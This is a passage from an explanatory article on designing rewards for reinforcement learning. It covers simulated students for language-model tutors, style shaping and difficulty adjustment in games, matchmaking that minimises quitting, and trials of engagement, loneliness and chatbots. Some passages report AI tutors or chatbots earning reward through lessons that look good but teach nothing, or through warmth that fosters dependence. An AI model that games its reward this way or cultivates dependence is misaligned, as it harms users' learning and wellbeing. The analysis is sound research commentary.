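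After training, PEARL's score for not leaking answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its average over the eight qualities rose from 69.1 to 84.2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, averaged 90.4. The final judge was a different model from the one used in training, but it scored the same eight qualities, so these results mainly show that PEARL learned to satisfy its rubric. Chang, Zhang and colleagues also report that teachers who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor produced them confirmed PEARL's advantage over other open tutoring systems. The teachers' judgments are stronger evidence that PEARL teaches well, but they don't show that students' learning lasts.

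PEARL can reward emotional support. EDUARDO's reward ignores it, and encouragement remained rare, at 2.0% of its tutor's moves. However, a PEARL tutor could in principle earn a high reward for a lesson that looks excellent but teaches nothing, whereas EDUARDO at least requires the student to do better on a new problem.

### How much does a simulated student resemble a pupil?

Developers use simulated students because reinforcement learning takes more lessons than any school would provide for an untrained tutor. A typical EDUARDO run has 100 training steps with 256 dialogues each, or 25,600 lessons in total, with 16 test attempts after each lesson.

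EDUARDO's student is a language model whose parameters never change. Any improvement comes entirely from text that the student wrote during the lesson and can still see during the test. The test therefore resembles an exam at which pupils may consult their own lesson notes. This is a clear improvement on letting the student see the tutor's answers, but it can't measure what a pupil will remember next week. The Turkish trial points to the danger that pupils will lose a skill, or fail to develop one, if a tutor does all their practice for them, but this can't happen to a student whose parameters never change.

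Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, list five ways in which simulated students can make a tutor look better than it is:

- **Fake confusion.** A model that is only acting confused may recover as soon as the tutor says anything. EDUARDO reduces this risk by giving its student problems that it really does get wrong.
- **Leaked answers.** The student may have information that a real pupil would lack, so that even weak teaching seems to work.
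- **Leaked profiles.** A description such as "easily distracted" may dictate the student's replies directly, which exaggerates the benefit of adapting to it.
- **Circular judging.** Related models may play the student, set the reward and grade the result, and so share the same biases. EDUARDO's tutors and its training judge all come from the Qwen family, although its student and its final judge do not.
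- **Unrealistic learning.** The student may sound plausible but differ from pupils in its mistakes, its persistence or how it responds to teaching.

Adak and colleagues cite studies with direct evidence that simulated students learn unrealistically. Teachers found the simulated students too attentive to be realistic, and the simulated students made different errors from real ones.

Trials with real pupils suggest that such a student leaves out impatience and reluctance to ask for help. EDUARDO's instructions tell the simulated student that it will face a test and should cooperate with the teacher. Pupils using Khanmigo mostly didn't ask for help when they made mistakes. On Eedi, 44.3% of the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages changed the pace, often because pupils were losing patience with its questions. One tutor described a typical response from pupils as "No, I've got it. I know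 what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A simulated student that always answers gives the tutor being trained no reason to stop asking questions, and EDUARDO's training more than doubled the tutor's requests for justification.

Few studies check whether any of this carries over to pupils. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies published up to August 2026 on language-model tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality, 10 measured what people learned, and one met their strict standard for testing transfer or delayed memory. From the human studies, they give a "conditional yes" to the question in their title, because the benefits depend on how the tutor is designed, how pupils use it and when researchers test them.

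There is even less evidence for reinforcement learning. Adak and colleagues classed 15 of the studies as training or optimising a tutor. Only one of those, the Taipei trial, measured human learning, and it didn't train the chatbot. None of the 14 studies that used simulated students measured learning in real students. Macina and colleagues haven't tested EDUARDO with pupils either.

One recent project did continue its training with real students. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed and trained a small program to choose among 20 versions of the model's instructions, depending on the school subject and topic. The reward was a weighted sum of 14 yes-or-no features of the conversation, including signs of understanding and curiosity. They weighted each feature by how strongly it was associated with learning outcomes that people had labelled.

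In simulation, the program came to favour instructions that asked the student to teach the topic to the chatbot. After the researchers added data from live conversations with Dutch high-school students, it switched to a warm, step-by-step coaching style. The teaching method that worked best with simulated students worked less well with real ones, at least by this score.

The researchers then looked at whether students went on to do practice exercises, using 656 conversations with 359 students. The share of conversations that led to practice was 19.6% with the company's existing instructions and 19.1% when the program always used the version it rated highest. When the program chose partly at random, which it did about a fifth of the time, the share was 28.1%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

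Conversations that led to practice had slightly higher scores on average (0.599 compared with 0.560), so the score is a weak sign of engagement. Its link to learning is less certain. When the researchers compared conversations with the same student, exercise accuracy was 76% after those with above-average scores and 70% after the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Most conversations led to no exercises, so the researchers had little other evidence of what students had learned.

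## Rewarding a good game

A racing game can use reinforcement learning in several ways. A program can learn to drive a lap as fast as possible, with a reward based on lap time. A designer might instead want a computer-controlled rival that drives recklessly but still finishes, and then someone has to judge what looks reckless. A program can also decide how good the rivals should be so that the player has fun, but then the reward depends on an experience only the player has.

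The famous results in Go and Dota 2 came from programs that learned to win games. Li's example was designing games, so those results aren't evidence against Li's claim.

### Playing in the designer's style

Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, worked on characters that have to suit the world of a game as well as do their job. In their simple navigation task, a circle has to get around two walls to reach a goal. When they rewarded it for speed, it scraped along the walls, which is the shortest route but would look odd in a character who is supposed to be human. Adding a penalty for being close to the walls could make the path swing too wide.

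The researchers let the designer compare short clips and pick the one closer to the intended style, then fitted a reward model to those choices, as in RLHF. The program had already learned to reach the goal, so it only had to learn the style. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an account of the same project, reports that 50 comparisons were enough. However, the researchers acted as the designer themselves, and the style was simple enough to check by measuring the average distance to the nearest wall.

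The next problem was to combine the two rewards. When the researchers first added the style reward to the task reward, the program could earn the most by going to the spot farthest from the walls and staying there. They fixed this with *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which here is its style score. For moving from s to the next situation s′, the program receives the task reward plus:

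F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, nearly all of these extra rewards cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, which counts for γ times as much, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel. If the final situation has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same situation and loses the same amount, so the policy that was best for the task is still the best.

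For example, suppose each step subtracts 1 point, γ is 1, and the style score is 3 in the middle of the corridor and 0 everywhere else. The route along the wall takes four steps. The central route takes five and passes through four positions in the middle.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Style score added at each step | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the wall | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Take the central route | −5 | 7 | −5 |
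| Take the central route, but wait 100 steps in the middle | −105 | 207 | −105 |

Shaping removes the reward for waiting, but also the reward for taking the central route. It guarantees that the best policy won't change, which is useful when the extra reward is only a hint about how to do the task, but strange to want when the purpose is to change how the program behaves. Aytemiz and colleagues acknowledge that shaping doesn't alter the program's final behaviour and say that it makes that behaviour easier to reach. They don't explain why their program still moved away from the walls.

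Training may have stopped before the program found the best policy, or the researchers may have left out the discount factor, γ. Microsoft Research describes subtracting the previous step's style score from the current reward but doesn't mention γ. If γ is 0.99, leaving it out means that about 1% of each style score is not cancelled, so the program still has a small incentive to show the style.

The researchers also wrote a scheduler that adjusts the weight on style during training. The designer sets a minimum for the task, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. The scheduler increases the weight on style while the program is well above the minimum, and reduces it as performance falls towards the minimum. In their experiment, the program started with a task reward of 150. When the minimum was also 150, the program could not give up any task reward for style and kept close to the walls.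 As the researchers lowered the minimum to 110, it moved further from them.

A limit of this kind still sets how much speed to trade for style, as limits did for the three lesson plans. But a designer can understand "15 seconds" much more easily than "four parts style to one part task", and can watch the result and change the limit. The objective is thoroughly subjective but seems manageable, because one person has the authority to settle it and can see everything relevant in a short clip.

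### Difficulty as an optimisation problem

A clip of someone playing a game doesn't show whether they are enjoying it. Most attempts to automate designing for enjoyment have used *dynamic difficulty adjustment*, which changes how hard a game is during play in response to the player. The usual rationale is flow theory, although *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* (Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, 2024) calls the field's reliance on it "unhealthy". Researchers commonly measure difficulty as the probability that a player succeeds, as *Statistical Modelling of Level Difficulty in Puzzle Games* (2021) notes.

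Older systems made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated and harder when the player seemed bored, but nobody had worked out the best amount to adjust it. Working at the games company Electronic Arts (EA), Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) treated this as an optimisation problem in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*. Their method suits games in which a player must win each level to unlock the next.

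They describe a player's position by two numbers, the level k and the attempt t. A player who wins goes to the first attempt at level k + 1, and one who loses goes to attempt t + 1 at the same level. After either result, the player may also quit, which in practice meant not playing for seven days. Let p be the probability of winning, a the probability of quitting after a win, and b the probability of quitting after a loss. All three can differ between levels and attempts. The expected number of rounds from this point on is:

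R(k, t) = 1 + p(1 − a)R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − p)(1 − b)R(k, t + 1)

The 1 counts the current round. Xue and colleagues estimated the quitting rates from earlier players, then worked backwards from the end of the game, choosing the p for each position that maximized R. This is planning with an estimated model, not learning by trial and error, though they suggest reinforcement learning for the first weeks after a game's release, when there are too few data to estimate the model.

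Suppose a player who doesn't quit will play an average of 20 more rounds after a win and 21 after a loss, because a player who loses still has this level to finish. If 2% of players quit after winning and 5% after losing, a win is worth 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 future rounds and a loss is worth 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, so the best choice is the hardest version of the level. If 10% quit after losing, a loss is worth only 18.9, and the best choice is the easiest version. The formula is linear in p, so the best choice is always one of these extremes unless the two values are equal.

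The objective counts a lost round as much as a won one. Xue and colleagues chose it partly so that the program couldn't do well by making the game so easy that players rushed to the end. But they gave finishing the game a value of zero. On the last level, losing is therefore worth more than winning, because the player might play another round, so the program should always pick the hardest version available. This probably affected few players, since the game had more than two hundred levels, but it's hard to imagine a designer choosing it deliberately when many players would count finishing as the best moment in the game.

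#### The trial at EA

Xue and colleagues tested the method in a mobile puzzle game in which players swap pieces to line up three of the same colour. A number from 0 to 99 determined the starting board, and on one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest board and 15% with the hardest. The researchers wanted a method that players wouldn't notice, because visible help would spoil the sense of accomplishment.

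The comparison group got random boards, as in the ordinary game. Over three phases, the researchers increased the share of players with adjusted difficulty from 10% to 40% and then 70%. The adjusted group played significantly more in every phase, on both iPhones and Android phones, with increases of 4.4% to 7.9% in rounds and 4.4% to 9.0% in minutes. Spending did not differ significantly between the groups.

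This is good evidence that the method increases play. The gain in minutes matters because the program was optimising the number of rounds, which it could have raised just by making each round shorter. Designers also used the results to identify levels that were too hard for most people, because the program kept recommending easier boards for those levels. Xue and colleagues didn't report asking any players whether they liked the game more.

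### Easier boards for players who are drifting away

A larger trial tested a much simpler rule. In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed an experiment by a company with a similar puzzle game. The game was free, but players could buy virtual coins and spend them on help, extra lives or passing a "gate". Every 20 levels from level 40 on, a gate made players either wait five days or pay about a dollar.

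The company made the game easier for people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. Pieces of the same colour became 20% more likely to appear together, or 100% more likely for those who had played five rounds or fewer. It also made special pieces more common. The company recalculated the difficulty every midnight, so someone who started playing a lot again would go back to normal boards.

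The company randomly assigned 41.8% of about 330,000 players to the adjusted game, and the researchers followed players for 12 weeks. The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because after that the difficulty depended on how much each person had played since the trial began.

| | Normal game | Change with the adjusted game |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won on the first day | 36.8% | +14.1 points |
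| Rounds played on the first day | 5.57 | +1.25 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.78 | +0.75 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | +2.7 points |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | +2.5 points |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | +2.0 points |

Some of the extra play on the first day could come from players losing fewer lives. A player who runs out of lives has to stop, so easier boards allow longer sessions even if players are no keener to play. Ascarza and colleagues also looked at only the rounds after which the player still had lives left. After those rounds, players with easier boards were 2.1 percentage points more likely to start another round within ten minutes, so having more lives doesn't explain all of the extra play.

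Over the following month, players in the adjusted group played on about one more day than the others and completed about ten more rounds. They reached level 44 on average, compared with level 42 for the others.

Players with easier boards spent more in total, even on the first day, although the company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder. They were less likely to buy help in any single round, but they played more rounds and were more willing to pay when they reached a gate. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the change brought in an extra 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days. They assumed typical advertising prices because the company didn't share its advertising revenue.

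For these players, making the game more generous also made it more profitable. The trial doesn't show that easier is always better, because it covered only people who were already playing little. Ascarza and colleagues expect that making a game too easy could put off people who want a challenge. They also ask whether easy boards stop players from developing skills they would need later.

A summary by Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, says that the strategy also "increases players enjoyment from playing". That may well be true, but the trial recorded wins, rounds, returns and purchases, not enjoyment. The summary also says that advertising revenue rose by 21% and purchase revenue by as much as 79%, but in the study those figures are the shares of the extra revenue that came from each source.

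### Choosing an opponent who keeps you playing

In a game between two people, the program can change the difficulty by choosing the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill because designers assume that people prefer a fair match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing the pairs that minimise the expected number of players who quit. Several of them worked at EA, and they began with data from one of its games. The share of players who stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

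| Last three results, oldest first | Players who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose two strong players have each just lost two games and two weaker players have each just won two. Assume that a strong player always beats a weaker one, that there are no draws, and that a player who wins after two losses has a 2.7% risk of quitting. A fair system would pair the strong players with each other and the weaker players with each other. The strong player who lost would then have three losses in a row and a 5.1% risk of quitting, while the one who won would have a 2.7% risk. The weaker player who won would have three wins in a row and a 3.7% risk, while the one who lost would have a 4.9% risk. The four risks add up to 16.4%, or about 164 players quitting for every thousand such groups.

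If each strong player faces a weaker one instead, both strong players recover with a win and both weaker players lose. The quitting risks then add up to 2 × 2.7 + 2 × 4.9 = 15.2%, or 152 players quitting. A system that minimises quitting would therefore choose two matches with predictable winners over two fair ones.

Chen and colleagues use a standard algorithm to find the best set of pairs in a much larger pool. They prove that pairing by skill is the best policy only under simplified assumptions about why people quit. They tested the system only in a simulation based on data from an EA game, where it kept more players than matching by skill. The quitting rates come from observing what people did after different results. People who often lose three in a row may differ from those who rarely do, so arranging a win for them might not reduce quitting as much as the rates suggest. Later work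 on this objective includes *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, published in *Management Science*.

Chen and colleagues point out that a company could replace quitting with another measure, such as time or "even spending". The algorithm would work the same way. But a competitive player may care about fair matches for their own sake, and could feel cheated on learning that the system had picked an opponent to end their winning run. None of these measures would reflect that objection unless the player found out and left.

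### A fractions game that kept its players

Refraction, the fractions game mentioned earlier, is a puzzle in which children split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. Many people who played it online soon quit. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used reinforcement learning to choose the order of its early levels, and predicted the results of new policies from old data.

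The early game had seven sets of two to four levels, and each set covered one concept, such as halves, ninths or spatial reasoning. The program chose six of the sets, one at a time. It earned 1 point for each set that a player completed after the first, and the final point also required the player to pass a test level. The researchers had data from 11,300 players who had received the sets in random order, subject to a few rules about what had to come first.

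The researchers then tried four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The learned policy earned 32% more reward (0.38 sets, or about one level) than both random order and the order the game's designers had chosen. The designers' order, which they had based on intuition and tested extensively, did slightly worse than random, though the difference wasn't significant. So experts in game design can't always tell what will keep people playing, and a program can learn this from data.

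Mandel and colleagues found that the learned policy mostly chose between two fixed sequences, depending on how well the player did in the introduction. Players who did well seemed to get halves next, while those who did badly got spatial reasoning, which involves no mathematics.

The trial therefore doesn't show that players learned more about fractions. A program can earn this reward by giving struggling players the levels they are most likely to complete, whether or not those levels teach mathematics. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that players can eventually complete most levels by trial and error. They defend the reward by arguing that children can't learn from a game they have left, and that completing a set takes some mastery. Both points are reasonable, but they make completion only a plausible sign of learning. The researchers considered it impractical to measure total learning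 because players could leave at any time and many would never reach a final test.

### Do players come back because they enjoy the game?

GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing* quotes an EA patent application that gives the usual argument for treating play as a sign of enjoyment. People enjoy a game less when it is too hard or too easy, so they play it less. (EA says it doesn't use its patented difficulty technology in its Madden, FIFA or NHL series, or in any of its online games.) Even if this argument is right, rewarding a program for play relies on the reverse inference, that people who play more are enjoying the game more. They may be close to finishing a level, or waiting for a win after a run of losses. And someone who loved a game may stop because they have completed it.

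The two can rise together. *An Analytic and Psychometric Evaluation of Dynamic Game Adaption* (2015) reported that adapting casual games to the player increased both session length and players' self-reported intrinsic motivation. This is better evidence than the EA or puzzle-game results because the researchers measured players' experience separately instead of inferring it from play.

Biemer and Cooper (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of MDP-based level assembly on player experience*, found a much weaker connection between what happened in a game and what players reported. They tested a small dungeon game and a small platform game, with 160 paid participants for each. Some participants played a fixed series of levels. For the rest, a program assembled levels from short segments and changed its plan after each win or loss. Everyone played until they finished the game or ten minutes had passed,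 then answered a standard questionnaire about challenge, mastery, curiosity, immersion and other parts of the experience.

| | Rounds won, fixed levels | Rounds won, adaptive levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game | 76% | 41–43% |
| Platform game | 13% | 29–50% |

Despite these differences, the groups' questionnaire answers barely differed. No item differed significantly between groups in the dungeon game, and the only one that did in the platform game was how easy the controls were to understand. People who won 13% of their rounds didn't report significantly more challenge or boredom than people who won half.

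Biemer and Cooper also compared two rewards for the program. One combined estimates of how difficult and how enjoyable each segment was, and the other gave more reward for segments further into the game. Players reported about the same experience with both. The estimates for the dungeon game came from models fitted to earlier players' ratings, but the enjoyment estimate for the platform game only measured how close the player's route came to enemies, so a better estimate might have made a difference there.

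Each group in the study had fewer than 40 people, too few to detect small differences. Biemer and Cooper also suggest that paid participants may have been happy to play any game instead of doing more tedious online work. Participants had to stay for ten minutes unless they beat the game, so the study can't show whether those who enjoyed it more would have played longer.

The results show why designers shouldn't use a win rate to measure how hard a game *feels*. A win rate records how often a player succeeded, but players who call a game "too hard" are comparing it with the difficulty they wanted. In the platform game, the typical player with fixed levels lost almost nine rounds out of ten, yet neither agreed nor disagreed that it was too hard. Biemer and Cooper remark that win rates that look low for their platform game would be high for Super Meat Boy, whose fans enjoy failing repeatedly.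 A program that aimed for a 50% win rate in both games would probably spoil one of them for its players.

The obvious alternative is to ask players. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier matchmaking system whose developers asked for feedback after each match and trained a neural network to predict enjoyment, but doubt that it could collect enough answers. A studio could use such a network as a reward model. It would have an advantage over a reward model for tutoring, because players are usually the best judges of whether they are having fun, while pupils can be wrong about whether they have learned something.

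The difficulty is getting answers from the right people. Suppose that 20 out of 100 players are still playing a game after a month and rate it 9 out of 10 on average. With a new version, those 20 stay and give the same ratings, and ten others also stay but rate it 6. The average rating among current players falls to 8, although nobody likes the game less and ten more people like it enough to stay. A program trained on that average would learn to drive away everyone except the most enthusiastic fans. To avoid this, the studio would have to choose whom to ask before the trial starts, and then get answers from all of them, including those who quit.

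## Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

A studio that got answers from every player, including those who quit, would know how much they enjoyed the game. It still wouldn't know whether they were glad to have spent forty evenings on it, or whether those evenings had done them any good. The same questions arise for social media feeds and chatbots, which have far more users. A designer could reward such a product for any of four things:

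- Use: how long people stay, how often they return and what they click.
- Approval in the moment: how they rate an item or a reply right after seeing it, for instance with a thumbs-up.
- Endorsement on reflection: whether, looking back, they are glad they used the product as they did.
- Wellbeing: how well their lives are going, whether or not they connect this with the product.

Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing often rise together, because people tend to return to things that they like and that help them. But any two of them can diverge.

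| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Use and approval | A passenger spends an hour on an airline's website trying to change a flight, and hates every minute. |
| Use and endorsement | Someone watches short videos until 2 a.m. and wishes the next day that they had gone to bed. |
| Use and wellbeing | A pill reminder takes five seconds a day and keeps a patient out of hospital. |
| Approval and endorsement | A cook enjoys a chatbot's praise for a restaurant plan, and a year later wishes it had questioned the rent. |
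| Approval and wellbeing | A lonely man likes chatting to a bot every evening and stops ringing his friends. |
| Endorsement and wellbeing | A runner with a training app ruins a knee finishing a marathon, and would do it again. |

A company can collect usage data on every user from its own logs at almost no cost. For the other three, it usually has to ask people, and the runner's case suggests that even honest answers may not settle what would be best for them.

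### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The usual argument for rewarding use is that people's behaviour reveals what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyse what happens when it doesn't. They compare a social media company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, while the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

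Suppose the time it takes to view one item in a feed would be worth 1.2 to the user if they spent it on something else. Feed A is hard to put down, so the user views ten items, worth 1 each. Feed B's items are worth 2 each, and the user leaves satisfied after two.

| | Items viewed | Value of the items | Value of the same time elsewhere | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
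| Feed B | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | +1.6 |

A program that maximises use would choose feed A. One that maximises approval might choose it too, because the user gets something out of every item in feed A, and ten small thumbs-ups outnumber two. Neither reward accounts for what else the user could have done with the time.

A user who knew all this would never open feed A, so it can hold only people who misjudge it. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that use can mislead a designer even when users judge a feed correctly. In their model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing what a visit is worth on average. Once the app is open, each item has a probability p of hooking an impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next item without consulting the reflective one. They call p the *moreishness* of the content. After each item, there is also a probability q that the reflective self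 still wants more. While it does, items are worth v each on average, and afterwards they are worth nothing. The time for one item is worth W elsewhere. On average, this gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the user wanted, and the second covers those that they viewed after they had had enough. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the feed more moreish has these effects:

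| Moreishness, p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a company can change only moreishness, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Every increase in moreishness up to that point lengthens the sessions, but any further increase makes the user quit altogether. A reward for retention, like the ones in the puzzle games, would keep the program from raising moreishness past that point but wouldn't make the program lower it.

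The company can't detect the problem from session length alone. If it instead found content that held people's interest for longer, with q = 0.8 and p = 0, sessions would also average five items, but the net value would be 10 instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy. Its error comes from how it interprets their behaviour, so removing advertising wouldn't fix it. They also prove that maximising use works nearly as well as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the two approaches lead to different content, the most-used content is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

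The model is theoretical, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That assumption is reasonable when the choice is about eating potato chips, but less obviously so when someone thinks they should read only serious journalism and is happier reading the football results.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is an audit of Twitter, now X, that compares how people use the platform with what they say they want. The company's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts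 the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without having first seen them in their feeds.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the reader's political opponents. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry after reading them, reasoning that people return to things that cheer them up. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

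Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm, which ranked tweets by engagement, made people spend more time on the site. But asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the most recent tweets, and its political choices 0.18 lower. So engagement was a weak guide to what people wanted, and ranking political tweets by it gave users tweets they wanted less than the most recent ones.

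Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated and picked the ten that the user most wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without making the selection more one-sided, but it added a goal that the users hadn't chosen.

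The audit covers a single point in time, and its pool of twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, leaves little to choose from. The ratings also involve only limited reflection, because people judged one tweet at a time rather than how they had spent their time overall.

### Hours of play and wellbeing

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of this question in games, found little support for the idea that heavy use is a sign of harm. The study used play logs from the publishers of seven games, including Animal Crossing and Gran Turismo Sport, and surveyed 38,935 of their players up to three times, about two weeks apart.

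The researchers measured wellbeing in two ways. Players reported in a questionnaire how often they had felt six pleasant and six unpleasant feelings in the past two weeks, which gave a balance on a 13-point scale. They also placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The researchers then estimated whether players who played more than usual for them felt better or worse in the following two weeks.

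An extra hour of play a day was associated with a change of +0.03 points in the balance of feelings (95% interval −0.09 to +0.16) and −0.04 on the ladder (−0.15 to +0.09). The researchers estimated that an average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference in how they felt. Players' motives for playing predicted their wellbeing better than their hours did.

The study was observational, and at most 3% of the players each publisher invited took part. Those who dropped out between surveys were already less satisfied with their lives at the start. The study could also have missed harm that built up over years. Still, a large average effect over a few weeks would probably have shown up.

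*Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 703 American adults who played on the Nintendo Switch. Hours played again didn't predict wellbeing, although the data couldn't rule out a small effect. How valuable players considered their game time did predict it. Happy people may think better of everything they do, so this doesn't prove that worthwhile play makes people happy. But it suggests that asking players to reflect on their play gives designers information that isn't in the logs.

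The results count equally against treating playtime as harmful and treating it as beneficial. If an extra hour makes no difference to wellbeing on average, maximising hours does not in itself favour the games that are good for people. Hours in these studies also varied for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday or a new job, so the near-zero average doesn't show how wellbeing would change if a program searched for whatever keeps each person playing.

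### Trials of chatbots

Several randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness offer firmer evidence about cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best known, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

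People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so longer use may not be the cause. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness.

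The MIT and OpenAI researchers got less clear results from the factors they randomised. In their March 2025 paper, they reported slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, and slightly more with personal topics than with open-ended ones. But in the abstract for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* on the Media Lab's website, they report no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one was better than using none.

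Later trials had better comparison groups. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest, in which a random half of the French participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to the AI rated the conversations as enjoyable. A developer who trained on those ratings would have seen no sign that the participants were worse off.

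Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in the participants' browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

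Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of these participants, and few used it mainly for company. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI. A person could, on reflection, endorse each of these uses of AI because it saved time, and still lose a little human company without connecting the loss to the product.

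Two smaller trials found no such harm. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a short journal. The chatbot relieved bad moods, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). They were also the most likely to keep texting after the study, so in that comparison continued use would have correctly identified the option that reduced loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group.

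Together, the trials make it fairly unlikely that current chatbots relieve loneliness for most people, and suggest that they may increase it slightly. Life satisfaction fell in the French trial, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing. Participants in both trials also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better with less AI.

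#### When approval fades

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial most directly relevant to rewards. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning warm, chatty and inclined to talk about itself as a friend would. In the trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated each conversation.

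In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they felt sadder when conversations with them ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" separating from "wanting", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

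RLHF relies on ratings that are closer to how people react in a first session than in a twentieth, so it would overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot a month later. Rewarding return visits could make things worse, because people increasingly wanted to keep using the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less.

### The GPT-4o update

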